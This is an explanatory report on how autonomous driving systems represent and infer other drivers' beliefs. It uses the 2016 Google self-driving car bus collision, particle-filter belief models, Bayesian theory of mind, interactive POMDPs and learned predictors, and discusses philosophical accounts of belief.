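# How accurately autonomous systems model what other agents believe, and what happens when the model is wrong

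## What it means to model another agent's beliefs

A self-driving car, warehouse robot or software agent that works among other agents has to anticipate what they will do, which depends partly on what they believe. A driver at a side road who has seen an approaching car will normally let it pass, but she may pull out if a van blocks her view. Some autonomous systems therefore carry a *belief model*, a representation of what another agent believes about the situation they share. Psychologists call the broader ability to attribute mental states to others *theory of mind*. In *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, Cuzzolin (2026) lists autonomous driving among the fields that have recently tried to build this ability into machines. The *ego vehicle* is the researchers' term for the autonomous vehicle whose point of view they adopt.

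On 14 February 2016, a self-driving Lexus that Google was testing hit the side of a city bus in Mountain View, California, injuring nobody. Waymo's *Scenes from the streets* (2016), a monthly report from when the company was still a Google project, describes the collision. The Lexus was driving itself along a wide boulevard and had pulled to the right edge of its lane to prepare for a right turn. Sandbags near a storm drain blocked its path, so it stopped. It let some other vehicles pass, then began angling back toward the middle of the lane at about 2 mph and touched the side of a bus passing at 15 mph. In its filing with California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which Live Science quotes, Google put the Lexus's speed at under 2 mph and wrote that contact came about three seconds after the test driver had seen the bus in the mirror.

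The Lexus had detected the bus, and its software predicted that the bus would yield because the Lexus was ahead of it. The test driver also expected the bus to slow or stop. Google could only guess what the bus driver believed: "we can imagine the bus driver assumed we were going to stay put." *Video shows Google self-driving car hit bus* (Pritchard, 2016), an Associated Press report, describes footage from the bus that shows not much more than a car's length between the bus and the vehicle in front of it. The transit agency concluded from the footage that its driver was not responsible.

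### Belief, intent and predicted behaviour

In philosophy, to *believe* something is to take it to be the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) points out that this need not involve deliberation. The bus driver may have assumed without thinking about it that the Lexus would stay where it was, and that would still be a belief. Beliefs can also come in degrees. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes full belief, which a person either has or lacks, from credence, a level of confidence between 0 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). A belief model can use either form: "she takes the road to be clear", or "she gives a probability of 0.9 to the road being clear".

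*Intent* is what an agent is trying to do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* distinguishes beliefs, which are true if the world is the way the believer takes it to be, from desires, which are satisfied if the world comes to be the way the person wants it. Intent belongs with desires, because a driver's intent to turn left, for example, can succeed or fail but cannot be false.

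*Predicted behaviour* is the ego vehicle's forecast of what another road user will do. The expectation that the bus would yield was such a forecast. Google said it was based on the two vehicles' positions and did not mention what the bus driver knew or expected. METRO Magazine's *Google autonomous car strikes Calif. city bus* (2016) blurs this by describing both the vehicle and the test driver as "believing" that the bus would slow, whereas the passage of the filing that Live Science reproduces attributes that belief only to the test driver. Such wording is not evidence that the Lexus had a belief model.

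Forecasting behaviour from position, or even from intent, misses cases in which belief makes the difference. Hamlet and Crane (2015), in *Joint Belief and Intent Prediction for Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Vehicles*, built their method around one of them. The ego vehicle is driving along a main road with the right of way. Another vehicle waits at a stop sign on a side road, and its driver wants to turn left, into the ego vehicle's lane. In their model the driver's steering and acceleration are a function of three things:

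$$u = h(x, B, I)$$

Here $x$ is the state of the driver's own vehicle (its position, heading and speed), $I$ is the driver's intent, and $B$ is the driver's belief about where the ego vehicle is. $B$ is a single assumed state, or empty if the driver has not noticed the ego vehicle. With $I$ fixed at "turn left", the driver yields if $B$ places the ego vehicle close by, but pulls out and cuts it off if $B$ is empty. Even if the ego vehicle infers $I$ perfectly, it cannot tell from $I$ alone whether the driver will yield.

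Knowing what a driver believes is also not enough to predict what the driver will do. Two drivers may both have seen the ego vehicle, yet one waits while the other, in a hurry, goes anyway. The bus driver in Mountain View may have noticed the Lexus edging out and decided not to give way.

After running thousands of variations of the incident in simulation, Waymo's engineers changed the software to treat buses and other large vehicles as less likely to yield. The change adjusts predictions of behaviour without modelling beliefs, so it helps whatever the bus driver believed. But it applies only to large vehicles, and would not help with a small car whose driver had not noticed the Lexus. Cuzzolin argues more generally that theory of mind could help in rare situations, where forecasts learned from past trajectories have little relevant data. He also points out that a system which learns its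 theory of mind from observation may lack observations of those same situations.

### Beliefs about beliefs, and what can check them

A *second-order belief* is a belief about another agent's belief, such as "she thinks I will stop". Google's guess that the bus driver assumed the Lexus would stay put qualifies, though people at Google formed it after the event. The expectation that the bus would yield does not, because it concerns what a bus will do. Having a second-order belief beforehand might have helped. A bus driver makes room for a car that is pulling out only if he expects it to pull out, and he had little reason to expect that of a Lexus that had been standing at the kerb and was now moving at 2 mph.

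*Common knowledge* extends this nesting without limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class whose instructor will be late. Every student may know this while thinking that nobody else does. Once one of them says it aloud, everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Game theorists rely on this condition to justify many of their solutions. Drivers sometimes need something close to it too. *Social planning for social HRI* (2016), a paper on human-robot interaction, describes two drivers who each wait for the other because that is the safe plan, so neither moves. If they have made eye contact, a nod or a wave breaks the deadlock, because each then understands who will go first and understands that the other understands it. According to the same paper, a driver cannot count on this with a young child, who may misjudge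 what the driver believes, so the driver may have to be more cautious. On El Camino Real in Mountain View, the bus came up from behind, and Google's account mentions no signal between the bus driver and the Lexus.

*Ground truth* is an independent record of the fact in question, against which engineers can score a model. Such a record usually exists for behaviour. When Google's self-driving Lexus hit a bus, California law required the company to keep the data from just before and after the collision. *Google self-driving car strikes bus on California street* (Pritchard, 2016) cites an insurance-law expert who said there should therefore be no "he-said she-said". The data from the Lexus can show who moved when, and how fast, but it cannot establish what the bus driver expected.

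The closest thing to evidence on that point is footage from a camera trained on the bus driver. CBS News' *Video shows Google self-driving car hit a bus* describes him opening his mouth in surprise and gesturing as if to ask why the Lexus had hit his bus. His surprise is some evidence of what he believed, since philosophers who define belief through dispositions include the disposition to be surprised when the belief turns out to be false. So he very probably did not expect a collision. But he would have looked just as surprised if he had thought the Lexus was parked, had seen it moving and expected it to wait, or had never noticed it.

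### False beliefs, disagreements and mismatches

Suppose a truck driver is about to turn right across a cycle lane, and a parked van hides a cyclist from her. She believes the lane is clear, which is a *false belief* whether or not an autonomous vehicle is nearby. If an ego vehicle across the road detects the cyclist, it and the driver *disagree* about the lane. The ego vehicle's model of her beliefs may still be correct, because it may represent her as thinking the lane is clear. A *belief mismatch* arises only if the model represents her as aware of the cyclist.

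Disagreement and mismatch are easy to confuse because the simplest belief model assumes everyone shares the ego vehicle's view of the scene. Under that assumption, every disagreement becomes a mismatch. Agreement is not evidence of truth, either. The Lexus software and its test driver agreed about the bus, and both were wrong.

The literature's use of the term "false belief" adds to the confusion. *ToMATO* (2025), a theory-of-mind benchmark for language models, distinguishes first-order false beliefs, which differ from reality, from second-order ones, in which B thinks that A thinks X but A actually thinks Y. The second kind is a belief mismatch, but the paper calls it simply "false belief" because the benchmark concentrates on it.

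The ego vehicle can be right or wrong about what the other agent believes, whether or not that belief is true, so there are four combinations. The examples below return to the side road, where a driver wants to turn left and the ego vehicle is approaching with the right of way.

| | The ego vehicle's model of her belief is right | The ego vehicle's model of her belief is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Her belief is true** | She has seen the ego vehicle, and the model has her aware of it. The ego vehicle keeps its speed and she waits. | She has seen the ego vehicle, but the model has her unaware of it. The ego vehicle brakes for nothing, and she may take the braking as an invitation to go. |
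| **Her belief is false** | A van hides the ego vehicle and she thinks the road is clear. The model represents this, and the ego vehicle brakes before she pulls out. | A van hides the ego vehicle and she thinks the road is clear, but the model has her aware of it. The ego vehicle keeps its speed and she pulls out in front of it. |

Placing the bus crash in this table requires some assumptions. Google guessed that the bus driver believed the Lexus would stay put. If that guess is right, the Lexus made the belief false by moving. If the Lexus also had a model of the driver's beliefs, and that model represented the driver as expecting the car to pull out, the crash would belong in the bottom right-hand cell. Google described no such model.

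The bottom left-hand cell is the reason to model beliefs. The other driver is mistaken, and the ego vehicle has modelled her mistake correctly, so it can act before the mistake shows in her car's movement. Hamlet and Crane simulated this at the side road 1,000 times. The ego vehicle was travelling at about 30 mph, and the other driver had roughly a 40 per cent chance of noticing it within the first second. She turned left into its path in 417 runs, wanted to turn left but yielded in 347, and turned right in 236. The ego vehicle braked as hard as it could whenever it inferred that she meant to turn left and believed the way was clear. It recognised all 417 dangerous cases and collided in 9 of them. In a separate set of 1,000 runs, a planner that braked only once part of the other vehicle had entered its lane faced 404 such cases and collided in 213.

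That comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of modelling beliefs, because the losing planner did not infer intent either. Better evidence comes from the 764 runs in which the driver intended to turn left. She cut in during 417 of them and yielded in the other 347, so a planner given only her intent would have had to brake in all of them or in none. The method also raised 13 false alarms, in which it predicted a cut-off but the driver noticed the ego vehicle and braked at the last second. In those runs the belief model may well have been right when the ego vehicle made its prediction, and the prediction failed because she then changed her mind.

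These results come from a simulation in which the other driver saw and acted according to the same kind of equations that the ego vehicle used to interpret her, so the vehicle's model of her was close to correct by construction. The experiment measures how much it helps to model a false belief correctly, but it does not show how often a model of a real driver would be correct.

### How papers number the orders

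Papers count layers of belief differently. Verbrugge (2013), in *Logic in the Lab*, treats "Bob knows that Alice knows that he wrote a novel under pseudonym" as a second-order attribution. Developmental psychologists count the same way. The title of Josef Perner and Heinz Wimmer's 1985 study of second-order beliefs in children, cited in *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026), begins "John thinks that Mary thinks that...". But Persiani and Hellström, in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, call "Bob thinks that Alice thinks X" a first-order theory of mind. They reach the second order only by adding a third person, Carl, who thinks about Bob.

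The two counts differ in whether they include the thinker's own belief. The sentence about Bob and Alice contains two beliefs, one inside the other, but Bob is modeling only one other mind. Driving papers often count only the other minds. *Autonomous Vehicle Decision-Making Framework for Considering Malicious Behavior at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) uses the term "first-order" theory of mind for inferring another vehicle's beliefs, although it computes the probability that the other vehicle is behaving maliciously, which is closer to intent.

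In this report, a belief's order is the number of nested beliefs. A belief about the world, including what another vehicle will do, is first-order, and a belief about another agent's belief is second-order. An ego vehicle that some papers describe as having a first-order theory of mind therefore holds second-order beliefs.

"Level-2" belongs to a different scheme, level-k reasoning, which ranks drivers by how they expect others to choose their actions. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Driver and Vehicle Interactions for Verification and Validation* (2016) illustrates it with an obstacle on the road. A level-0 driver brakes hard without considering the car behind. A level-1 driver changes lanes instead, assuming that the driver behind is level-0 and would also brake hard, perhaps without stopping in time. A level-2 driver assumes that the others are level-1. *A Survey on Autonomous Vehicle Control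 in the Era of Mixed-Autonomy* (2020) describes the two-driver case, in which the level-2 driver's action depends on the other driver's, which in turn depends on the level-2 driver's own.

A level-2 planner holds a second-order belief, roughly "she takes me for a level-0 driver", so the numbers happen to coincide. But level-k models nest assumptions about how people reason, and every driver in such a model can have a perfect view of the road. A level-2 planner may therefore be unable to represent that the other driver has not seen it. A higher level also does not imply more careful driving. *Adaptive Robust Game-Theoretic Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) describes level-0 drivers as aggressive, because they implicitly assume that others will yield, and level-1 drivers as cautious. It leaves out level-2 drivers because they would behave much like level-0 drivers. This report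 uses "level" for these models and "order" for beliefs.

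## How an autonomous system represents another agent's beliefs

Vehicle sensors don't measure what another driver believes. The designer of a belief model therefore has to choose how the software stores a belief and how it updates that belief from sensor measurements, such as positions and speeds. Hamlet and Crane made both choices explicitly in the side-road simulation described in the previous section, and their design is simple enough to follow step by step.

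### A driver who may not have looked

The other driver's belief $B$, which is either one assumed state of the ego vehicle or empty, changes according to two equations:

$$O_t = k(S_t, \beta, e_t) \qquad\qquad B_{t+1} = g(B_t, O_{t+1})$$

Here $S_t$ is the true state of both vehicles at time $t$, $O_t$ is what the driver observes, and $e_t$ is random error. The function $k$ first checks whether the ego vehicle is in the driver's *isovist*, the region to which she has a clear line of sight. If a building or another vehicle blocks the view, she observes nothing. If the view is clear, she notices the ego vehicle with probability $\beta$ in that time step. If she notices it, she observes its true state plus some error. The function $g$ turns the observation into a belief, with no further randomness.

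Each time step lasts 0.1 seconds, and Hamlet and Crane set $\beta$ to 0.05, which gives the 40 per cent chance of noticing within the first second ($1 - 0.95^{10}$). With a clear view, the chance rises to 64 per cent after two seconds and 79 per cent after three. They cite no measurement of real drivers to support this value of $\beta$.

The ego vehicle uses the same equations to interpret her. It runs a *particle filter*, an algorithm that keeps many complete guesses going at once. Each guess, or particle, specifies where both vehicles are, what she believes, and which way she wants to turn. At every time step the filter does three things:

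1. It moves each particle forward by one step, drawing at random whether the driver in that particle notices the ego vehicle.
2. It compares the resulting positions, headings and speeds with the measured ones, and gives more weight to particles that come close.
3. It draws a new set of particles in proportion to those weights, so that good guesses multiply and bad ones die out.

If a particle has her wanting to turn left and aware of the ego vehicle close by, it predicts that she will wait. A particle with the same intent but an empty $B$ predicts that she will pull out. If her car starts to swing left, particles of the second kind come to dominate, so the filter estimates belief and intent together. Hamlet and Crane chose a particle filter because the unknowns include both continuous quantities, such as position, and discrete ones, such as left or right, a mix that the usual Kalman filters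 handle badly. It also let them avoid dividing the road into a coarse grid.

The filter estimates whether the other driver has noticed the ego vehicle from $\beta$ and the line of sight alone until her movements favour one group of particles over another. After two seconds of clear view, it would give the same probability of 0.64 whether she was looking straight at the ego vehicle or at her phone.

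In an emergency the autonomous car brakes at 16 feet per second squared, so from 30 mph it needs about 2.75 seconds and 60 feet to stop. Because stopping takes that long, inferring the other driver's belief and intent early helped the car avoid 98 per cent of imminent collisions, compared with 47 per cent for the reactive planner. But the filter's own model generated the simulated drivers, so the filter was never tested on a driver who followed a different rule for giving way.

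Because $B$ is a single state, the model cannot represent the driver as 70 per cent sure that the road is clear. The spread of the particles represents the ego vehicle's uncertainty about her belief, not her own uncertainty. $B$ also covers only the ego vehicle's state, so it cannot represent that she has missed a cyclist, or that she expects the ego vehicle to slow down to let her out.

### One update, with numbers

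The weighting in step 2 applies *Bayes' rule*, which revises a probability based on evidence. Here is a single update worked by hand, with illustrative numbers.

Suppose the ego vehicle starts with a probability of 0.6 that the driver at the side road has not seen it. Her car then creeps forward. The belief model assumes that a driver who has not seen the ego vehicle creeps with probability 0.9, and one who has seen it with probability 0.05. The revised probability is:

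$$P(\text{unseen} \mid \text{creep}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.6}{0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.05 \times 0.4} = \frac{0.54}{0.56} \approx 0.96$$

The ego vehicle now assigns a probability close to 1 that the driver has not seen it. That estimate depends heavily on the 0.05, the assumed probability that a driver who has seen an approaching car will edge forward. Many such drivers do edge forward, to get a better view or to be ready for the next gap. If they do so half the time, the denominator becomes $0.54 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.74$ and the estimate drops to 0.73. The prior and the observation are the same in both calculations, so the drop comes entirely from the changed assumption about how aware drivers behave. The ego vehicle cannot check that assumption by watching this one driver more closely.

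Drivers who have seen the ego vehicle might creep "half the time" because half of them are patient and creep with probability 0.05, while the other half are hurried and creep with probability 0.95. The same observation would then give a probability of 0.73 that she has not seen the ego vehicle, 0.26 that she has seen it and is in a hurry, and 0.01 that she has seen it and is patient. The difference between the first two cases hardly affects the decision to brake, since she may pull out in either. It matters much more for the decision to sound the horn, which may well stop a driver who has not looked but will have less effect on one who has looked and decided to go.

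An autonomous system can also misjudge what a driver has seen by treating related observations as independent evidence. Suppose the ego vehicle uses the more cautious figure of 0.5 but counts half a second of creeping as five separate observations, one for each tenth of a second. Each observation multiplies the odds that she has not seen the vehicle by 1.8, so the probability rises from 0.6 to 0.97. But a driver who has begun to creep usually keeps creeping, so the last four observations add little to the first.

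### Inferring beliefs and desires together

Hamlet and Crane compare their approach to a model from cognitive science called *Bayesian theory of mind*. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011) developed it in *Bayesian Theory of Mind* to explain how people infer each other's desires and beliefs. In their example, a hungry student leaves his office to buy lunch from a food truck. He can see the Korean truck but walks past it and around a building until he can see the only other parking spot, where the Lebanese truck is parked. He then goes back to the Korean truck. Most observers conclude that he wanted the Mexican truck, which is not on campus that day, and that he falsely believed it was behind the building.

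The model produces the same conclusion by treating the student as a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, a standard description of an agent that chooses a series of actions without seeing everything that matters. The student assigns a probability to each possible arrangement of trucks and updates it as new parts of the campus come into view. He also has a small chance of missing something in plain sight. Each truck gives him a certain reward, each step reduces his total reward, and he usually takes the action with the best expected result.

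Run forwards, this description yields actions from beliefs and desires. An observer has to run it backwards. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, write out the calculation for a single action:

$$\Pr(B, D, P, S \mid A) \;\propto\; \Pr(A \mid B_1, D)\,\Pr(B_1 \mid P, B_0)\,\Pr(P \mid S)\,\Pr(B_0, D, S)$$

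The factors follow the order of events from right to left. The rightmost is the observer's prior over the student's starting belief $B_0$, his desires $D$ and the situation $S$. The second is the probability that he perceives $P$ in that situation. The third is the probability that his belief changes from $B_0$ to $B_1$, and the fourth is the probability that someone with belief $B_1$ and desires $D$ would take action $A$. In the side-road example, the prior was 0.6 and the action term was 0.9.

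This representation is richer than Hamlet and Crane's $B$, because the student's belief is a set of probabilities. The observer can think it likely that the student was nearly certain the Mexican truck was there, and less likely that he was only hopeful. The extra detail makes the inference harder, because a strong desire with a weak belief can produce the same walk as a weak desire with a strong belief. Baker and colleagues point out that a hand moving towards a glass shows what a person wants more directly than any movement shows what she thinks is in the glass.

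To test the model, the researchers showed 16 people animations of such walks and asked them to rate the student's desires and initial beliefs. The model's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.90 for desires and 0.76 for beliefs, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Ratings from a version that assumed the student always knew where the trucks were correlated at 0.67 for desires but only 0.11 for beliefs. A driving planner makes the same assumption if it gives every road user the ego vehicle's view of the scene. In the 2017 paper, the full model scored 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs across 73 scenarios. Both papers compared the model's ratings with people's judgements rather than with the student's actual beliefs, because the student was a shape on a screen and had none.

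The method also depends on the agent behaving fairly sensibly. In five of the 78 original scenarios, the student took a long route when a shorter one would have given him the same information. No combination of beliefs and desires explained this, and these scenarios produced most of the model's largest errors in 2011. The 2017 analysis excluded them, but a vehicle on the road still has to respond to drivers whose behavior makes no sense.

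A second experiment in 2017 used the model to infer facts about the world from an agent's behavior. Participants watched someone search for a food cart and had to infer where each cart stood without seeing the carts. The model's inferences correlated with theirs at 0.91. A similar inference would be useful when an ego vehicle's view is blocked. If the car in the next lane brakes for no visible reason, its driver may have seen a pedestrian whom the ego vehicle cannot see.

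Cuzzolin calls Bayesian theory of mind the mainstream approach to handling uncertainty about mental states, and recent papers have tried to make it work outside small hand-built worlds. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) keeps the same scheme of inverting a POMDP to recover a goal and a belief. *AutoToM* (2025) addresses the earlier step of deciding what the model should contain. Its program proposes a set of mental variables for each question, runs the inference, and adjusts the set if necessary. In the driving designs discussed here, people chose the variables in advance, so if a driver's behaviour depends on something they left out, the system will always mistake it for the effect of some other belief.

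### Agents that model each other

The student in the food-truck world has no reason to wonder what anyone thinks of him. But a driver waiting to pull out may decide whether to go based on whether she thinks the ego vehicle will slow down for her. To represent her decision, the ego vehicle needs a model of her that includes her model of the ego vehicle.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, provide one in the *interactive POMDP*, or I-POMDP. In an ordinary POMDP the agent's beliefs concern the physical state of the world, $S$, and other agents appear only as noise that disturbs it. In an I-POMDP the beliefs range over pairs:

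$$IS_i = S \times M_j$$

Here $M_j$ is the set of possible models of the other agent $j$. Some are simple and ascribe no beliefs to $j$, such as one in which $j$ picks each action equally often. Others, called intentional models, describe $j$ as a rational agent with preferences and beliefs. Those beliefs may be about agent $i$, including what $j$ thinks $i$ believes. For example, an autonomous vehicle could represent a wet road and another agent who expects the vehicle to stop as one possible state, and assign that state a probability.

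Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi use a standard puzzle to show what an agent misses when it treats another agent as noise. The agent faces two doors, one hiding a prize worth 10 and the other a tiger worth −100. It can listen for a growl, which loses 1 and indicates the wrong door 15 per cent of the time. Another agent may also be opening doors, but the designer models this as random disturbance. Two growls from the same side then count for less, because the tiger may have moved between them. The agent also can't learn from repeated encounters what the other agent tends to do. Likewise, an ego vehicle that treats the car at the side road as noise learns nothing about its driver when she edges out twice.

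The extra detail requires more computation. To update its belief about her, the ego vehicle has to take each candidate model of her, predict what she would do under that model, consider what she might then observe, and work out how each observation would change her belief. It can then compare the results with what it has measured. If her model contains a model of the ego vehicle, predicting what she would do means repeating the whole procedure for that nested model.

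*Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014) adapts the particle filter to this problem. Its version draws the same number of particles at each layer, so the total grows exponentially with the number of layers. With 100 particles per layer, representing a belief about the world takes 100 particles. Including another agent's belief takes 10,000, because each of the 100 particles then contains 100 more, and a third layer takes a million.

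Planning further ahead multiplies the computation again. In the tiger puzzle an agent has three possible actions and hears one of two growls, so each belief can lead to six new ones after one step and 7,776 after five. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz consider only likely observations, which reduces this growth substantially but does not eliminate it. *Learning from Humans as an I-POMDP* (2012), which applies the framework to learning from people, also recommends sampling but says computation will "remain a major problem".

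With unlimited nesting, no algorithm can compute the best action exactly, although approximations can get increasingly close. Practical versions therefore stop at a fixed depth, so they fall short of common knowledge, which has infinitely many layers. Many systems use only a few layers. Baker and colleagues describe their model as a special case of an I-POMDP in which the observer models an agent that models nobody. Level-2 inverse games, which the next section examines, go a little further and infer what each agent believes the others want.

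### Drivers who read each other's motion

One way to represent mutual expectations with less computation is to forecast the other agent's movements without modelling its reasons. In *Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023), at Delft University of Technology, use this approach to model two human drivers approaching a point where their lanes merge. Each driver has a plan for the next four seconds, a belief about where the other car will be during that time, and a limit on acceptable risk. The drivers communicate only through position and speed, which each observes continuously and without error.

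The belief consists of 16 bell curves over the other car's future position along the track, one for each quarter of a second. At first, each curve centres on where that car would be if it kept its speed, and the curve's width reflects how hard the car could brake or accelerate. Twenty times a second, the driver uses Bayes' rule to update every curve with the other car's latest speed. The perceived risk is the highest probability of a collision at any of these moments, given the driver's own plan. When this risk passes an upper threshold, the driver changes the plan, preferably by doing more of the same, such as braking harder.

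Game-theoretic models of traffic usually assume that each player already knows at least part of what the others are trying to maximise. Hypergames, covered in a later section, relax this assumption by letting each agent play a different game. Siebinga and colleagues drop the assumption, and their drivers start with no information about each other and learn from motion. These drivers' beliefs also draw on past observations, whereas players in most of the game-theoretic models consider only the current state.

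The simulated behaviour looks plausible. In one run the two cars would have cleared each other by 20 centimetres, and the driver in front sped up slightly to widen the gap, although the planning rule does not reward keeping a distance. When both drivers started level at the same speed, the one who tolerated more risk went first. But raising the cautious driver's lower risk threshold from 0.2 to 0.3 reversed the order. The cautious driver then accelerated hard to get clear, because the model does not count high speed as risk. Predicting who goes first therefore requires knowing the drivers' thresholds as well as their beliefs. The paper does not fit the model to data from human drivers, and a simulated car following another keeps a gap of a few metres, whereas people at similar speeds keep 12 to 23 metres.

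Siebinga and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in the belief update. Every observation makes the driver more certain, even when it contradicts the previous one. Under the published formulas, ignoring drag, the curve for where the other car will be in four seconds starts with a standard deviation of about 6.7 metres. One observation cuts this to 2.5 metres, and after half a second it is below one metre. The observed speeds don't affect the curve's width. If the other driver alternates between braking and accelerating, the centre of the curve moves back and forth while the curve keeps narrowing. The researchers note that a person would keep more possibilities in mind, but they leave open how to fix the update.

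In this report's terms, the drivers in the Delft model hold first-order beliefs because they predict what another car will do. An ego vehicle that used the model to interpret a real driver would hold the second-order belief that the driver expects the ego vehicle to be at a certain place in three seconds, but it would not represent why the driver expects that. The researchers suggest adding a full theory of mind in future work.

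### Predictors with no place for a belief

Many forecasting systems do not represent other agents' beliefs. They learn from recorded traffic to predict a set of trajectories for the vehicles they observe. *Constructing the Umwelt* (Sang, 2025) describes one family of these systems, based on MotionLM, which encodes the movements of several road users as discrete tokens and predicts them much as a language model predicts words. Sang, who proposes a rival design, objects that such systems capture statistical regularities in the data rather than causes.

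A predictor of this kind can still be right about a driver with a false belief. If its training data contain enough side roads with parked vans, it may learn that cars behind vans pull out more often, and forecast accordingly. But it doesn't represent what she has seen as a separate quantity, which an engineer could inspect or change to predict what she would do after hearing a horn. Cuzzolin similarly objects that trajectory prediction by pattern recognition cannot explain the reasoning behind its forecasts.

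In the 2017 food-truck experiments, Baker and colleagues also tested a rival model that used only surface features of the student's motion, such as whether he was heading towards a truck, with weights fitted to the participants' answers. It matched their judgements of his beliefs about as well as the full model did (0.77 against 0.78), but it did much worse on his desires (0.62 against 0.91). It also did much worse at inferring where the hidden carts stood (0.61 against 0.91), even though the researchers had fitted new weights for that task. The result shows that doing well on one kind of question about beliefs may not mean doing well on another. Modern neural networks are far more capable than this handful of weights, so a learned predictor might not fail on the same questions.

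Driving papers often use "belief" to mean something other than what another agent believes. In Sang's planner, the "belief" is the ego vehicle's own understanding of the road scene, summarised in 16 tokens that the planner learns by trying to reproduce recorded trajectories. *Autonomous Vehicle Decision-Making Framework for Considering Malicious Behavior at Unsignalized Intersections* uses a "first-order" theory of mind to estimate malice and assumes that vehicles broadcast their positions and speeds to one another and know one another's payoffs. It has no obvious way to represent a driver who is unaware of the ego vehicle.

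Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe in *DriveMind* that driving systems built on language models tend to settle on one interpretation of a scene and act on it. But a car that slows down may be yielding, preparing to turn, or reacting to something out of view. *DriveMind* therefore keeps four weighted interpretations, written in ordinary language. About twice a second, a vision-language model, which takes in camera images as well as text, rewrites each interpretation using the latest image and scores it. The scores change the weights, and a faster controller turns the weighted mixture into a path.

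The researchers compared this with the same system limited to a single interpretation, generated afresh each time. They tested both versions on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in a driving simulator. Adding what they call belief tracking raised the driving score, which combines distance completed with penalties for infractions, from 68.50 to 81.37 out of 100. The share of routes completed without any infraction rose from 41.36 to 54.09 per cent. Some of the largest gains in driving score came at intersections without traffic lights and in encounters with oncoming traffic. At intersections with lights, the success rate fell from 12 to 4 per cent.

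DriveMind tracks only its own beliefs. It prompts the vision-language model for a plausible account of the traffic scene and of what the ego vehicle should do next, including whether nearby road users are yielding, crossing or braking, but not for what those road users have noticed or expect. Shi and colleagues list hypotheses about other road users' intentions, not their beliefs, as future work. The result is good evidence for maintaining several explanations of a scene at once, but not evidence about modelling other drivers' beliefs.

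The result may overstate the benefit of considering several explanations. With two interpretations instead of four, the driving score was 70.00, barely above the single-interpretation system. But the two covered only going straight and stopping, while the four added slowing down and changing lanes, so some or all of the extra gain may come from the wider choice of manoeuvres. The researchers also say that the weights are not probabilities that an interpretation is true. Under the scoring instruction, each interpretation is scored on how well it fits "what the ego vehicle should do now", so a false account of the scene could score well if it led to sensible braking.

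### What each design can hold

The designs differ most clearly in what they can represent about the driver at the side road. Representing more is not always better, because the ego vehicle has to estimate each additional quantity, often from a second or two of another car's motion.

| | "She has not noticed the ego vehicle" | "She is only 70 per cent sure the road is clear" | "She expects the ego vehicle to stop for her" |
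|---|---|---|---|
| Hamlet and Crane | Yes, as an empty $B$ | No, because $B$ is a single state | No, because $B$ covers the ego vehicle's present state only |
| Bayesian theory of mind | Yes, through a blocked view or a failure to notice | Yes | Not in the food-truck version, where only the student acts |
| Interactive POMDP | Yes | Yes | Yes, as part of her model of the ego vehicle |
| Siebinga and colleagues | No, because each driver always observes the other's position and speed | In part, as a spread of positions the other car may reach | Yes, as predicted positions, without a reason |
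| Learned trajectory predictor | No separate variable | No separate variable | No separate variable |
| Shi and colleagues | Only if the generated text happens to mention it | Only if the generated text happens to mention it | Only if the generated text happens to mention it |

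## Whether a model of someone's beliefs can be right or wrong

Suppose an autonomous vehicle models a driver at a side road as unaware that the vehicle is coming. Engineers can check the resulting forecast of her behavior by observing whether she pulls out or waits. Checking whether she was actually unaware is harder, and what would count as a check depends on what a belief is.

### What would make a belief model true

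Philosophers who are *realists* about belief think a belief is an inner state with content. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) says that, on this view, asking whether someone has a particular belief is like asking whether she has a particular virus, because there is a fact about what is going on inside her that observers can often guess correctly. The main form of realism is *representationalism*, which *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (2022) describes as probably the dominant model of belief in recent academic philosophy. It holds that a driver who believes the road is clear has something in her mind that represents the road as clear. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that representation must also function as a belief, for instance by being available when she decides what to do. A model of the driver's beliefs is then right if she is in the state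 it ascribes to her.

*Interpretationists* begin with prediction instead. Dennett describes a strategy he calls the *intentional stance*, which predicts what someone will do by treating her as a rational agent, working out what she ought to believe and want given her situation, and assuming she will act accordingly. For him, a person believes that the road is clear if the most predictive interpretation of her includes that belief. Donald Davidson, the other leading interpretationist, imagined an observer trying to interpret a stranger's unfamiliar language by watching the stranger's behavior. On his view, a being has beliefs if such an observer could in principle succeed.

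Dennett argues that observers can choose whether to predict behaviour by attributing beliefs, but how well this strategy works is an objective fact, so belief is not a matter of opinion. He also rejects interpretations that fit the behaviour but predict nothing new. One could say that a lectern stays put because it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, but everybody already knew it would stay put. Similarly, if investigators conclude after a crash that a driver must have thought the road was clear because she pulled out, their account may be just as empty unless it also predicts something else about her.

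A harder case is a driver who glances towards the ego vehicle for half a second, in good light and with a clear view, but doesn't notice it because she is thinking about a gap in the traffic from the other direction. She then pulls out.

A realist asks whether the glance left a representation of the ego vehicle that could influence her decision. Light from the vehicle reached her eyes, and some early stage of vision may have responded, but that is not a belief if none of it could affect her choice to go. In that case, a model that represents her as aware of the ego vehicle is wrong. The realist also asks whether she believed the road was clear or had no belief about that stretch of it, since she might pull out either way. Hamlet and Crane's belief variable does not distinguish these two cases, because it is empty for any driver who has not noticed the ego vehicle.

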